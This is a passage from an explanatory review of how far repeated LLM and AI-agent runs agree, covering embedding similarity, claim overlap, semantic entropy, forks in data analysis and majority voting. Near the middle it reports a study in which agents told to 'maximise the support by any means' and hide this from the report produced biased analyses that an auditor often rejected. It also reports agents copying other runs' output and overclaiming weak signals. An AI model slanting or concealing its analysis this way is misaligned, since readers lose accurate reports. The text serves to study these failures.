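which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The trouble is that the score mostly reflects topic and wording, and adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes either.

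Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. One embedding model gave the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Eight of the nine models in this example rated the negation closer to the original, and the ninth rated the two equally. This result is worse than average, but even among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation only 77% of the time. Longer text has the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a long sentence about research grants that differ only by the words "very well". Their similarity score was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

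Some software relies on these scores to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested one such check on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it caught none of them. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", each followed by the same words about patients with chest tightness, scored 0.96, and the check flagged only scores below 0.60. Frias's explanation is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the best two of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher in 79 to 90% of comparisons. So embeddings carry some information about meaning, but the usual cut-offs don't use it well. The test sets were small and came from a single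 project.

This weakness complicates a study of repeated document extraction. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants*, Siebers and Frantz (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 answer 44 questions about how one published simulation study used data. They ran the same prompt eight times, each in a new conversation, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of answers.

| Type of question | Number | Average similarity between runs |
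|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as the publication's reference | 1 | 0.921 |
| Descriptive, such as which data the researchers used | 23 | 0.750 |
| Evaluative, such as how good the reporting is | 5 | 0.586 |
| Explanatory, such as why they chose those data | 13 | 0.551 |

The model seems more consistent on "what" questions than on "why" questions, though part of the gap may be wording, because there are more ways to phrase a reason than a reference. Siebers and Frantz advise people to check the "why" answers more closely and compare several runs of them, which seems sensible. They treat cosine similarity as a coarse sign of shared topic, not as a measure of correctness. The two questions with the lowest scores asked why something was absent or unused, which papers often don't explain. Wide variation between runs may therefore be a useful sign that the document doesn't contain the answer.

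### Matching claims and measuring the overlap

A better comparison starts by splitting each report into claims. Zhai and colleagues used a language model for this in their experiments on deep research agents. They first prompted it to extract every factual statement with its source and surrounding passage. A second prompt had it break the statements into minimal facts, so that "The EU approved the AI Act in 2024 and introduced new compliance requirements" became two facts. A model then judged which facts from different runs were the same. The first prompt excluded opinions and speculation, which might include the report's recommendation, so recommendations still need to be compared separately.

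Jaccard overlap is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct items in the two together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The two loan memos share six of their 12 distinct claims (8 + 10 − 6), so their claim overlap is 6/12, or 0.5. The overlap is 7/20, or 0.35, for entities and 5/40, or about 0.13, for sources.

Although the overlap is only 0.5, three quarters of the first memo's claims are in the second. The score also depends on the memos' lengths. If the second memo had contained all eight of the first memo's claims and 12 others, the overlap would be only 0.4 without any disagreement. The lender should therefore keep the counts as well as the score, and read the six unmatched claims. If one memo mentions a lawsuit, the other may omit it or state that there are no lawsuits. The omission and the denial lower the overlap by about the same amount,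 but only the denial is a contradiction.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Jaccard overlap compares two lists at a time. When ten runs each give a short answer to one question, it is more useful to know how many different answers there are and how often each occurs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a measure for this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

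Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which linguists call mutual entailment. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent answers to a question about the capital of France. "Refuse the loan because debt has doubled" implies "Refuse the loan", but not the other way round, so they go in different groups unless the lender compares only the verdicts. The software takes the answers one at a time and tests each against the first member of every existing group. If none matches, the answer starts a new group.

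In the simpler version of the measure, a group's probability $p_k$ is its share of the runs, and the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

If seven runs recommend approval, two refusal and one a smaller loan, the three entropy terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten runs agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which turns 0.80 nats into 1.16 bits, while *HalluScan* (2026) divides by the maximum, which gives 0.35. It's better to report the split, because entropy alone can mislead. A five-to-five split has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, lower than the 7–2–1 split, even though the 7–2–1 split has a clear favourite.

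Farquhar and colleagues generated ten answers per question and checked whether high entropy predicted mistakes, in 30 combinations of models and sets of questions. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy based on exact wording. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, and the answers were about a sentence long. The measure does not detect errors a model makes consistently, and its grouping of answers by meaning can be too strict. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998, the software put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

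Some later versions change the grouping step. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes one that groups answers whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. This looks risky, because all nine models in Cao's example scored the negated sentence at 0.93 or more, though this version uses a different embedding model. Entailment models may not solve the problem either. When Frias tried one on the altered instructions, it scored 0.83 on the first set of texts but 0.53 on a separately written set, where 0.5 is chance. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) raises a different objection, that the probabilities a model assigns to whole answers can shift a lot after small changes to the model. The version that counts runs does not use those probabilities.

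To apply the idea to longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues took 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 had written about 21 people. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of those answers and the original claim identified false claims better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

### Testing each sentence against fresh runs

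*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a simpler method that does not use questions. It tests one response by generating 20 more from the same prompt. A model then judges whether each of the 20 supports each sentence of the first response. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. If the answer is "yes" for 14 samples and "no" for the other six, the sentence scores 0.3. The reasoning is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned, whereas details it invents will vary between responses.

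GPT-3 wrote 238 short Wikipedia-style articles for the test, and human annotators judged only 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate. The method picked out inaccurate sentences considerably better than measures based on the model's own token probabilities. The human ratings were not perfectly reliable. When two people rated the same sentence, their agreement beyond chance was 0.60 with three categories and 0.75 with two, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

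Those articles averaged only about 185 tokens, so the samples had less room to differ in what they covered. In a 5,000-word report, a true fact that the other runs happen to omit gets the same "no" as a false claim that they contradict. For long reports, it would be better to count supported, contradicted and unmentioned claims separately. The reader can then ask the model direct questions about the unmentioned claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

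### How much real reports overlap

In long research reports, "not mentioned" is likely to be the most common outcome. The ten reports that Pykälä and Kaski got from their cybersecurity prompt had a median of 5,292 words, 162 distinct entities and 79 web addresses. Across the 45 pairs of reports, the median Jaccard overlap was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations. With 162 entities in each report, an overlap of 0.12 means about 35 appear in both. The same entity rarely appeared with the same source in both reports. The typical pair shared four of 678 entity-source combinations, and the median overlap was 0.0073.

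The overlap was highest for geopolitical actors and the groups behind attacks, and close to zero for security products, targeted software and attack techniques. There are far fewer well-known hacking groups than products that a report might mention.

Pykälä and Kaski also drew discovery curves, which count how many distinct items a reader has met after $k$ reports:

$$C(k) = |X_1 \cup X_2 \cup \dots \cup X_k|$$

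where $X_i$ is the set of items in the $i$-th report. Since the count depends on the order of reading, they averaged it over 1,000 random orders. A curve flattens when further runs add little that is new. Most of these were still rising almost in a straight line at the tenth report, and only the curves for attackers and geopolitical actors were exceptions.

Someone who wanted a complete list of vulnerable products could not have relied on any one of these reports. The result is harder to interpret for someone who wanted a recommendation, because Pykälä and Kaski did not compare the reports' claims or conclusions. Two reports can name the same company and draw opposite conclusions about it, or reach the same conclusion through different examples. The researchers do not claim that their figures apply to other systems, prompts or subjects.

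Low overlap between two reports' sources is weak evidence of unreliability. Suppose that 1,000 web pages would support a report equally well and each run picks 80 of them at random. On average, two runs would share 80 × 80 / 1,000 = 6.4 pages out of 153.6 distinct ones, an overlap of about 0.04. Every source would still be good, and the reports could reach identical conclusions. An overlap of about 0.01 with 79 sources per report would require a pool of just under 4,000 pages, which is not implausible for a subject like cybersecurity.

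Agents don't pick pages at random. Shao and colleagues found that Google returned much the same top results when they sent it the same query twice at almost the same time, so the agents in Pykälä and Kaski's runs probably sent different queries or chose differently among the results. A reader can find out whether this matters by taking claims that appear in both reports and checking whether each of the different sources supports them. An overlap of 0.01 would be much harder to excuse if the lender had given the agent a fixed folder of ten documents.

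### Which stage varies most, and what reduces it

Zhai and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with findings varying more than citations. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of shared items by the square root of the product of the lists' lengths, and subtracted the average from 1. (For the claims in the two loan memos, this gives 1 − 6/√80, or 0.33.) The result averaged 0.76 for findings and 0.44 for citations. If the lists were equally long, two runs shared about 24% of their findings and 56% of their citations. The same conversion gives about 21% of entities and 2% of citations for Pykälä and Kaski.

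The two studies therefore differ mainly on citations, and their designs may explain why. Zhai and colleagues asked questions with a definite answer, used a search tool designed to return the same results for the same query, and added randomness to only one of the agent's operations at a time. Each report cited about six web addresses. Google's agent had an open-ended prompt and could cite dozens of pages.

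Of the three operations, updating the interim conclusions produced the most variation in answers, findings and citations. Zhai and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by making the model fill in fixed headings, such as established facts, open questions and contradictions, and did something similar for the summaries. To make the early searches more consistent, they generated several sets of queries and kept only the queries that appeared in every set. They tested these changes on 20 new questions, running a larger model on a hosted service ten times per question.

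| Change to the agent | Correct answers | Pairs of runs with different answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 62% | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Fixed headings for summaries | 28% | 58% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fixed headings for conclusions | 32% | 52% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Fixed headings for both | 36% | 44% | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Common queries only | 32% | 50% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
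| All of these | 36% | 38% | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The average of the three measures of variation fell from 0.69 to 0.47. That is a drop of 22 percentage points, or about a third, though Zhai and colleagues call it a 22% reduction. The gain in accuracy is less certain because it is based on only 20 questions. Lowering the temperature to zero on the hosted service did not make the answers more consistent, as 70% of pairs differed, compared with 62% at a temperature of 1. With all the changes in place, two runs typically shared only about 39% of their findings, but 62% of pairs gave the same answer, so answers can be fairly stable even when the claims overlap little.

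### Checking the extraction by hand

All these measures depend on software that extracts and matches the items, and its mistakes can look like differences between runs. Suppose two reports contain exactly the same claims, and the software has a 90% chance of finding each claim in each report. It will find 81% of the claims in both reports and 99% in at least one, so the overlap will be 0.82 instead of 1. If the chance is 80%, the overlap falls to 0.67.

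Matching errors can raise the overlap score, when the software treats two different claims as the same, or lower it, when the software fails to recognise a paraphrase. Pykälä and Kaski did not fully audit their extraction, but their spot checks suggested that it was inconsistent about whether to merge different versions of the same model. The score also depends on how finely sentences are split into claims. In an example in Zhai and colleagues' prompt, one sentence about an American football player's four teams becomes eight facts, two for each team. If both reports contained a sentence like that, it would count as eight matches.

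A lender can look for these errors in an hour or two. The lender should first run the extraction twice on the same report. An overlap below 1 must come from the software, but an overlap of 1 doesn't rule out errors, since the software may miss the same claims both times. The lender should then list the claims on a page or two of each report by hand and see which ones the software missed or split.

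To check the matching, the lender can read about 20 pairs that the software matched and the 20 unmatched pairs that look most alike, since two unmatched items chosen at random will usually be unrelated. The lender should look for an added "not", a changed number or unit, and a "must" that has become "should". The similarity check in Frias's study handled changed quantities and weakened obligations worst. If correcting the errors in this sample would noticeably change the overlap, the lender should fix the extraction before drawing any conclusion about the runs.

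## Repeated data analyses: how far conclusions diverge and why

People who analyse the same data to answer the same question often reach different conclusions. Cui and Alexander cite a 2018 study in which 29 research teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), one claim from each of 100 published studies was independently reanalysed by at least five analysts, and only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study within a set tolerance.

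Much of this disagreement comes from forks, the points in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible. For example, analysts must decide how to handle missing values, which other factors to adjust for and how to calculate the margin of error. AI agents face the same forks, but they can easily repeat an analysis hundreds of times, and each run leaves code behind, so researchers can find out which choices changed the result.

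### Where the estimates diverge

An experiment by Cui and Alexander shows how early runs can diverge. They asked six models to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, identify the reappointments, count them by department and year, test whether the reappointment rate depends on the number of appointments, and draw a chart. A manager might give a junior analyst the same task. The models made 480 attempts in total, across four temperature settings and two prompt styles.

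The results differed most from a human analyst's in the second and third steps, identifying and totalling the reappointments. Some models had already left out files or read the years differently. A program has to sort the records chronologically to recognise a reappointment, and when two records tied, the sorting method determined which counted as first. Some runs kept records with no department and others dropped them, which changed the data used in the final test. The estimates clustered, as expected if a few early choices determined most of the result.

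Most runs, like the human analyst, found no significant relationship, although their estimates varied in size and even in sign. A small number had a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) large enough that someone could have reported an effect. All of these came from runs in which Cui and Alexander gave the whole task in a single prompt rather than splitting it into five. With five prompts, however, a failure at one step stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with a single prompt and none with five.

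A single choice of method can account for nearly all of the variation. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market and asked each to estimate six yearly trends. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and whether the agent had counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variance. Typically, agents that counted dollars found that volume rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a point.

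Both answers can be true. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so it can rise while fewer shares change hands. The agents gave different answers because "volume" has two meanings, and a reader who received only one of the reports might not have noticed the ambiguity.

The 95% is the highest figure among the six trends. The most influential fork explained 88% of the variance for the gap between buyers' and sellers' quoted prices and 62% for how far trades move prices, but only 14 to 21% for the other three trends. One of those three was market efficiency, which some agents measured by autocorrelation, or how strongly one price change predicts the next. If autocorrelation goes from −0.1 to −0.2, its signed value falls but its size grows. Agents that tracked the size typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign typically found a fall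 of 0.6%.

The choices also depended heavily on the model. For market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Sonnet used autocorrelation, while every agent running on Opus used a different measure. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted volume in shares, and the middle half of the estimates spanned only 1.7 points. Someone who reran only the OpenAI agents would have seen fairly close agreement and might not have learned that measuring volume in dollars reversed the direction of the result.

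Even 150 runs can leave out choices that people make. All of the Claude agents fitted a trend line to the data, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of the same kind had worked from relative changes. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions encouraged the trend line. By contrast, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report that agents capture much of the variation among human researchers. But Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, point out that those agents received example analyses that differed in seven ways fixed in advance, which may have widened the range of their analyses.

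Some variation comes from failed runs rather than forks. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) gave GPT-4o 41 university data science questions, 100 times each. On moderately difficult charts and hard predictive models, fully correct and failed answers were about equally common. GPT-4o and the other models they tried are old, so current ones may well fail less often.

### What happens when the right answer is known

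The correct conclusion is rarely known for real data, so studies of repeated analyses usually measure disagreement rather than error. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, generated artificial stock returns so that the correct conclusion would be known. An agent received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, and had to judge whether it could forecast later returns better than the historical average would. The disagreement between Opus, Sol and Terra runs described earlier comes from this experiment.

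In 110 of the samples, none of the predictors was related to the returns. The agents still reported that they could beat the average in 16% (Sol), 34% (Opus), 35% (Qwen3-32B) and 44% (Terra) of these samples. A conventional statistical test, adjusted for the number of predictors it tried, gave a false positive in 8%.

Opus and Terra also detected more of the weak real signals than the conventional test did, but they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test until it gave as many false positives as each agent, none of the commercial agents had a clear advantage, and Qwen3-32B did worse than the test. The design may be a little unfair to the agents, as Liu acknowledges. Each sample had at most one real predictor with a simple linear effect, the kind of effect the conventional test is designed to detect.

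The original instructions set no standard of evidence for a positive verdict. Liu then added a sentence telling the commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried.

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Weak real signals reported, no rule | Weak real signals reported, 5% rule |
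|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for this comparison, so their false positive rates differ slightly from the earlier ones. The rule worked, but Sol and Terra became stricter than it required and missed most of the real signals. Even a conventional test set to give only 1% false positives would have detected about 25% of those signals. When a user adds such a rule, "no effect found" is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

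Another option is to have the agent only search for a model and submit its forecast. Researchers then judge the forecast with a test chosen in advance, on data the agent never saw. When Liu tried this, the false positive rate was no more than 5%, but the test detected only 25 to 28% of the weak signals. The held-back data must also be independent of the data the agent worked with. In another set of artificial samples, the same sequences of returns recurred in both, so a pattern the agent learned from its own data could still work on the held-back data.

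Rerunning an analysis on the same data shows only part of the uncertainty. Among samples with equally strong signals, differences between runs on the same sample accounted for 26% of the variance in Opus's verdicts, 41% in Sol's and 46% in Terra's. The rest came from differences between samples. If a sample happens to contain a misleading pattern, most runs may reach the same wrong conclusion.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, propose altering the data in reasonable ways to test whether an agent can tell signal from noise. A user could do something similar by shuffling the outcome column of a table, so that any real link with the other columns disappears, and then sending the same request. An agent that still reports a strong effect in several shuffled copies has shown that its verdict on the real data deserves little trust. (Shuffling is a poor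 test for data in which each value depends on the one before, such as monthly sales.)

### How the request steers the conclusion

A sentence about earlier research can also change an agent's verdict. In a separate experiment, Liu gave the commercial agents 160 samples three times each: once with neutral instructions, once with a sentence saying prior research indicated a genuine signal, and once with a sentence saying forecasting was very unlikely to work.

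| Agent | Reported a signal after the sceptical sentence | After neutral instructions | After the optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A careful human analyst would also reasonably take earlier research into account. But the agents had no way to check the sentence about it, and the optimistic version led to more positive verdicts even on samples that contained no signal. If a lender mentions that it expects a scheme to work, the finding may reflect that expectation rather than the data.

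In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that merely optimistic or sceptical instructions had much smaller effects. They had four models analyse three datasets: the soccer data, an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and a survey used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. They specified in advance which quantity each analysis had to estimate, which rules out confusions like the one over trading volume. Each model worked under five sets of instructions, giving 4,946 runs in total. An AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and rejected about a third of the runs.

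| Instructions | Runs rejected |
|---|---|
| Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Assume that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximise the support by any means, and don't mention this in the report | 57% |

The share of runs supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points between the first and last sets of instructions in the television study, and by 66 points in the programming study. Most of the increase came from telling the agents to search for support. The auditor narrowed the gap by removing many of the more aggressive analyses, but the remaining ones still leaned towards the conclusion the instructions favoured.

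The results may differ from Liu's partly because Bertran and colleagues required a confidence interval and a p-value for a specified quantity, whereas Liu's agents could decide how much evidence was enough. This is only a guess, since the models and tasks also differed. Either way, it is safer to leave hopes and hunches out of the request and to state how much evidence a positive conclusion requires.

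### Why review between agents did not settle the disagreement

In two further stages, Gao and Xiao tested whether agents would agree more after criticising each other's work. In the first, each agent revised its analysis after receiving written reviews from other AI agents. Although 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, the estimates remained about as spread out as before. The changes were at least as likely to move an estimate away from the middle as towards it.

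Then each agent saw the five highest-rated reports. Within the groups that settled on a common measure, the range of the middle half of the estimates shrank by 80 to 99%. But the agents seem to have copied the examples without judging which measure was better. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the examples had contained a convincing argument for one measure, the agents should mostly have moved towards it.

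Gao and Xiao used simple prompts and a single round of review, and a better-designed process might do more. For now, it makes sense to keep runs separate until they have all finished, which can take some effort. In early trials without isolated workspaces, agents found and copied other agents' output.

### Tracing a disagreement to its source

When two runs disagree, the user can start by finding the earliest step at which they differ. The user can save a few simple facts after each step, such as the number of rows, the number of missing values and the total of each important column, and compare them in order. The first difference may be harmless, so the user tests it by copying the second run's choice into the first run's code and rerunning it with nothing else changed. If the conclusion flips, that choice was enough to cause the disagreement. Otherwise the user keeps the change and moves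 on to the next difference.

The right response depends on what kind of difference it is.

| Cause | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The request, the data's documentation or plain arithmetic rules out one of the choices. | Fix it and rerun. |
| Underspecified request | The person who asked could settle the matter by explaining what they meant. | Specify it and rerun. |
| Defensible fork | The question is clear, but more than one choice is still reasonable. | Run each choice and report the spread. |

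Leaving out one of the 12 appointment files was an error, because the task was to combine them all. The request needed to specify whether to count dollars or shares. Missing values can fall into any of the three categories, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a lender offered free financial advice to 1,000 of its borrowers and wants to know whether they defaulted less often than 1,000 similar borrowers who received no advice. One run of the analysis concludes that the advice helped, and another that it did harm. Both runs started with the same number of loans, 2,000, but 250 of them had no outcome recorded. When cleaning the data, the first run dropped those loans, leaving 1,750, while the second kept them and counted them as defaults.

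| | Advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 80 | 190 |
| Repaid | 720 | 760 |
| Outcome blank | 200 | 50 |
| Default rate if blanks are dropped | 80 / 800 = 10% | 190 / 950 = 20% |
| Default rate if blanks count as defaults | 280 / 1,000 = 28% | 240 / 1,000 = 24% |

Both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, so neither memo would look doubtful on its own. If the lender's manual states that staff leave the field blank when they write off a loan, the first run made an error. If the lender wanted to compare only loans with a known outcome, the first run's answer is valid, but the lender should have specified that.

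If nobody knows what the blanks mean, the choice is a defensible fork and the lender should report both results. It can also work out how much depends on the blanks. If the same share $q$ of the blank loans in each group ended in default, the two groups have equal default rates when

$$80 + 200q = 190 + 50q$$

which gives $q = 110/150$, or about 73%. The advised borrowers did better unless more than 73% of the blank loans went bad. That is quite possible if loans go blank when borrowers stop answering letters, and unlikely if a branch lost some files. The lender now has a specific question to investigate, which is more useful than two memos that contradict each other. It might start by asking why four times as many outcomes are blank in the advised group, since the same share may not apply to both.

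With hundreds of runs, comparing pairs by hand is impractical. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, which uses language models to extract the decisions from each run's code, group equivalent ones and identify the forks. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses and 19 by human teams, and found 317 forks, most of which came up in only a few analyses.

To find the forks that matter, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options,

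$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the share of analyses that took option $i$, and never reaching the fork counts as an option too. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives only 1.2. A fork was pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and its effective number was above 1.5. Seventeen forks qualified.

How an analysis calculated its standard errors had the strongest association with its verdict, and how it treated players with a missing skin-tone rating had one of the next strongest. These associations don't prove that any choice changed the verdict, because analyses that shared one choice often shared others. Even a wider set of 36 forks explained only about 29% of the variation in verdicts when tested on analyses left out of the fit. Swapping one choice at a time in the code, as above, gives much better evidence of why a particular pair of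 runs reached different verdicts.

Balaji and colleagues estimate that 7 to 9% of the decisions in the code appeared nowhere in the written reports, so reading the reports alone would have missed them. This estimate roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model did the reading. The chart also varies from run to run. Repeating the last grouping stage on identical input gave between about 281 and 317 forks, but the widely shared forks were stable. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached in one full build of the chart also appeared in the other full build.

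### Running every defensible combination

Changing one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of choices and reports how the conclusion changes. If the lender has three ways to treat blank outcomes, two definitions of default and two ways to count firms that borrowed twice, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 analyses. Each complete set of choices is called a specification.

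A specification curve displays the results by plotting the estimates from lowest to highest with their margins of error, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. If all the low estimates come from counting blanks as defaults and all the high ones from dropping them, the reader can see that this choice explains the difference. In a similar chart of the agents' own analyses of the television data, Bertran and colleagues found estimates on both sides of zero, even among the runs that the auditor had accepted.

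Ten forks with three options each make 59,049 specifications, many of which may be worthless. Gao and Xiao therefore divided the work among four agents, which they applied to ten published papers. The first agent listed the possible choices, and the second judged whether each was valid before anyone had seen an estimate. It rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The third ran combinations of the four to eight most important forks, along with some of the questionable options, and the fourth checked its code. This produced 1,755 estimates and cost $28 to $96 per paper.

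Gao and Xiao report two main figures for each paper: the share of specifications in which the effect has the published direction, and the share in which it is also statistically significant. The direction mostly held, but the effect was often not significant. In one paper, the effect had the same direction in all 216 specifications. It was significant in 58% of the distinct specifications that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative, so accepting the finding means accepting that definition. Five of the ten papers gave an explicit assurance about their analysis, such as that a choice made no difference, that their own data did not support.

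These shares can't be read as the probability that a finding is true, because they count near-identical specifications separately and leave out any fork that nobody thought of. One paper's result was significant in 47% of specifications, but 90 of the 91 significant ones also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. Gao and Xiao checked for this separately because it can't be seen from the percentage alone.

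A multiverse analysis has forks of its own. When a model from a second company repeated the whole process, its overall verdict matched the first model's on only six of the ten papers. On one of the others, the second model did not propose a control for a trend that began before the change under study, and 46% of its specifications supported the published result, compared with 10% of the first model's. Gao and Xiao recommend combining the lists of forks from several models. The lender should also ask someone who knows its records, since a model may not account for blanks that mean a write-off.

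### Questions without data

The same idea applies to questions that no dataset can settle. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, observe that a chatbot asked "Should we fear death?" may answer the easier question of whether fearing death is useful, without saying so. Their system shows users such decisions. The first might be whether death is total annihilation or a transition to something else, and further decisions follow until the system reaches an answer. The user can go back, choose differently and see where the answers diverge.

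It is harder to decide what belongs in such a multiverse than in one for data analysis, where the steps of the analysis suggest the choices. Ye and colleagues worked with an expert in each field to set standards for which decisions are worth raising and which steps in an argument are acceptable. The system then generates a set of decisions, checks it for missing or overlapping options, and fixes any problems. A decision's effect on the answer is also less certain. Dropping a row from a table changes a total in a predictable way, but telling a model to assume that death is a transition may change its wording without much effect on its reasoning.

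Fifteen people tried the system on philosophy, poetry and written guidelines for how an AI should respond to difficult requests. They said it helped them see the decisions behind an answer and explore alternatives. These reports are encouraging, but they are better evidence of how people experienced the system than of whether they reached better answers.

A lender can use the idea without special software. If two memos on the same accounts disagree and neither contains an error, one may be written for a lender that wants to avoid any loss and the other for a lender that can accept some losses in return for growth. More runs won't show which memo fits, because only the lender can decide how much loss to accept.

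### The temptation to keep the preferred run

Because AI analyses are easy to rerun, people can also repeat them until they get the conclusion they want. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) warns that agents speed up an old problem in science, in which researchers produce many plausible analyses and select the ones that support a publishable claim. If one run in five recommends refusing a loan, someone who wants a refusal and runs the analysis ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one, and the memo they keep may contain no errors.

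This is a serious objection to running an analysis several times, but stopping at one run doesn't answer it, because readers can't tell whether a published run was the first or the tenth. The objection is another reason to fix the number of runs in advance and report them all. Bertran and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis should disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data. Their most extreme instructions told the agent to keep its purpose out of the report, so the report alone may not reveal how someone obtained it.

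Analysts can also manipulate a multiverse analysis by adding options that favour one side. Judging the options before seeing any estimates, as Gao and Xiao's second agent did, makes this harder. Balaji and colleagues took a different precaution in ForkSCOPE. Its viewer shows which forks are most strongly associated with the outcome but hides the direction of each option's effect, so users have to choose options on their merits.

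Because AI reruns are inexpensive, readers can also use them to check published results. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents the documented method of one of the human teams in the soccer study and let them make any choices it left unspecified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the undocumented choices had made little difference. If a published estimate instead lay at the far edge of the reruns, its authors would need to explain why.

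## When agreement between runs is evidence of truth

If ten runs out of ten recommend approving a loan, their agreement is evidence that the recommendation is right, provided the runs err independently. A question usually has many wrong answers but only one right one, so independent errors should scatter, and an answer that keeps coming back is probably true. Two strangers who separately report the same number plate have probably both read it correctly. If both got the number from the same newspaper, though, the second report adds nothing to the first.

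For two runs, the value of agreement is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the chance that a run is right about a particular question, and $C$ the chance that two wrong runs give the same wrong answer. If two separate runs agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2\,C}$$

| Chance that each run is right | C = 25% | C = 50% | C = 75% | C = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 69% |
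| 40% | 64% | 47% | 37% | 31% |

The last column applies to every yes-or-no question, because such questions have only one wrong answer. If each run is right only 40% of the time on such a question, agreement between runs is evidence against their answer. Other things being equal, two runs that calculate the same debt ratio are therefore better evidence than two that both recommend approval.

### What a majority vote strengthens

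With 11 runs and a yes-or-no question, at least six must be right for a majority vote to be right, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}p^k(1-p)^{11-k}$$

If each of 11 independent runs has a 60% chance of being right, the majority answer is right about 75% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance and the wrong runs all give the same answer, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. With 101 runs, these figures are about 98% and 2%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes how the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, extra runs make it more likely to win.

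The most common answer across runs can be right even when most runs are wrong, if the wrong runs are spread across different answers. Suppose 40% of runs are right and the rest divide evenly among six wrong answers. In 100 runs, the right answer appears about 40 times and each wrong answer about ten times.

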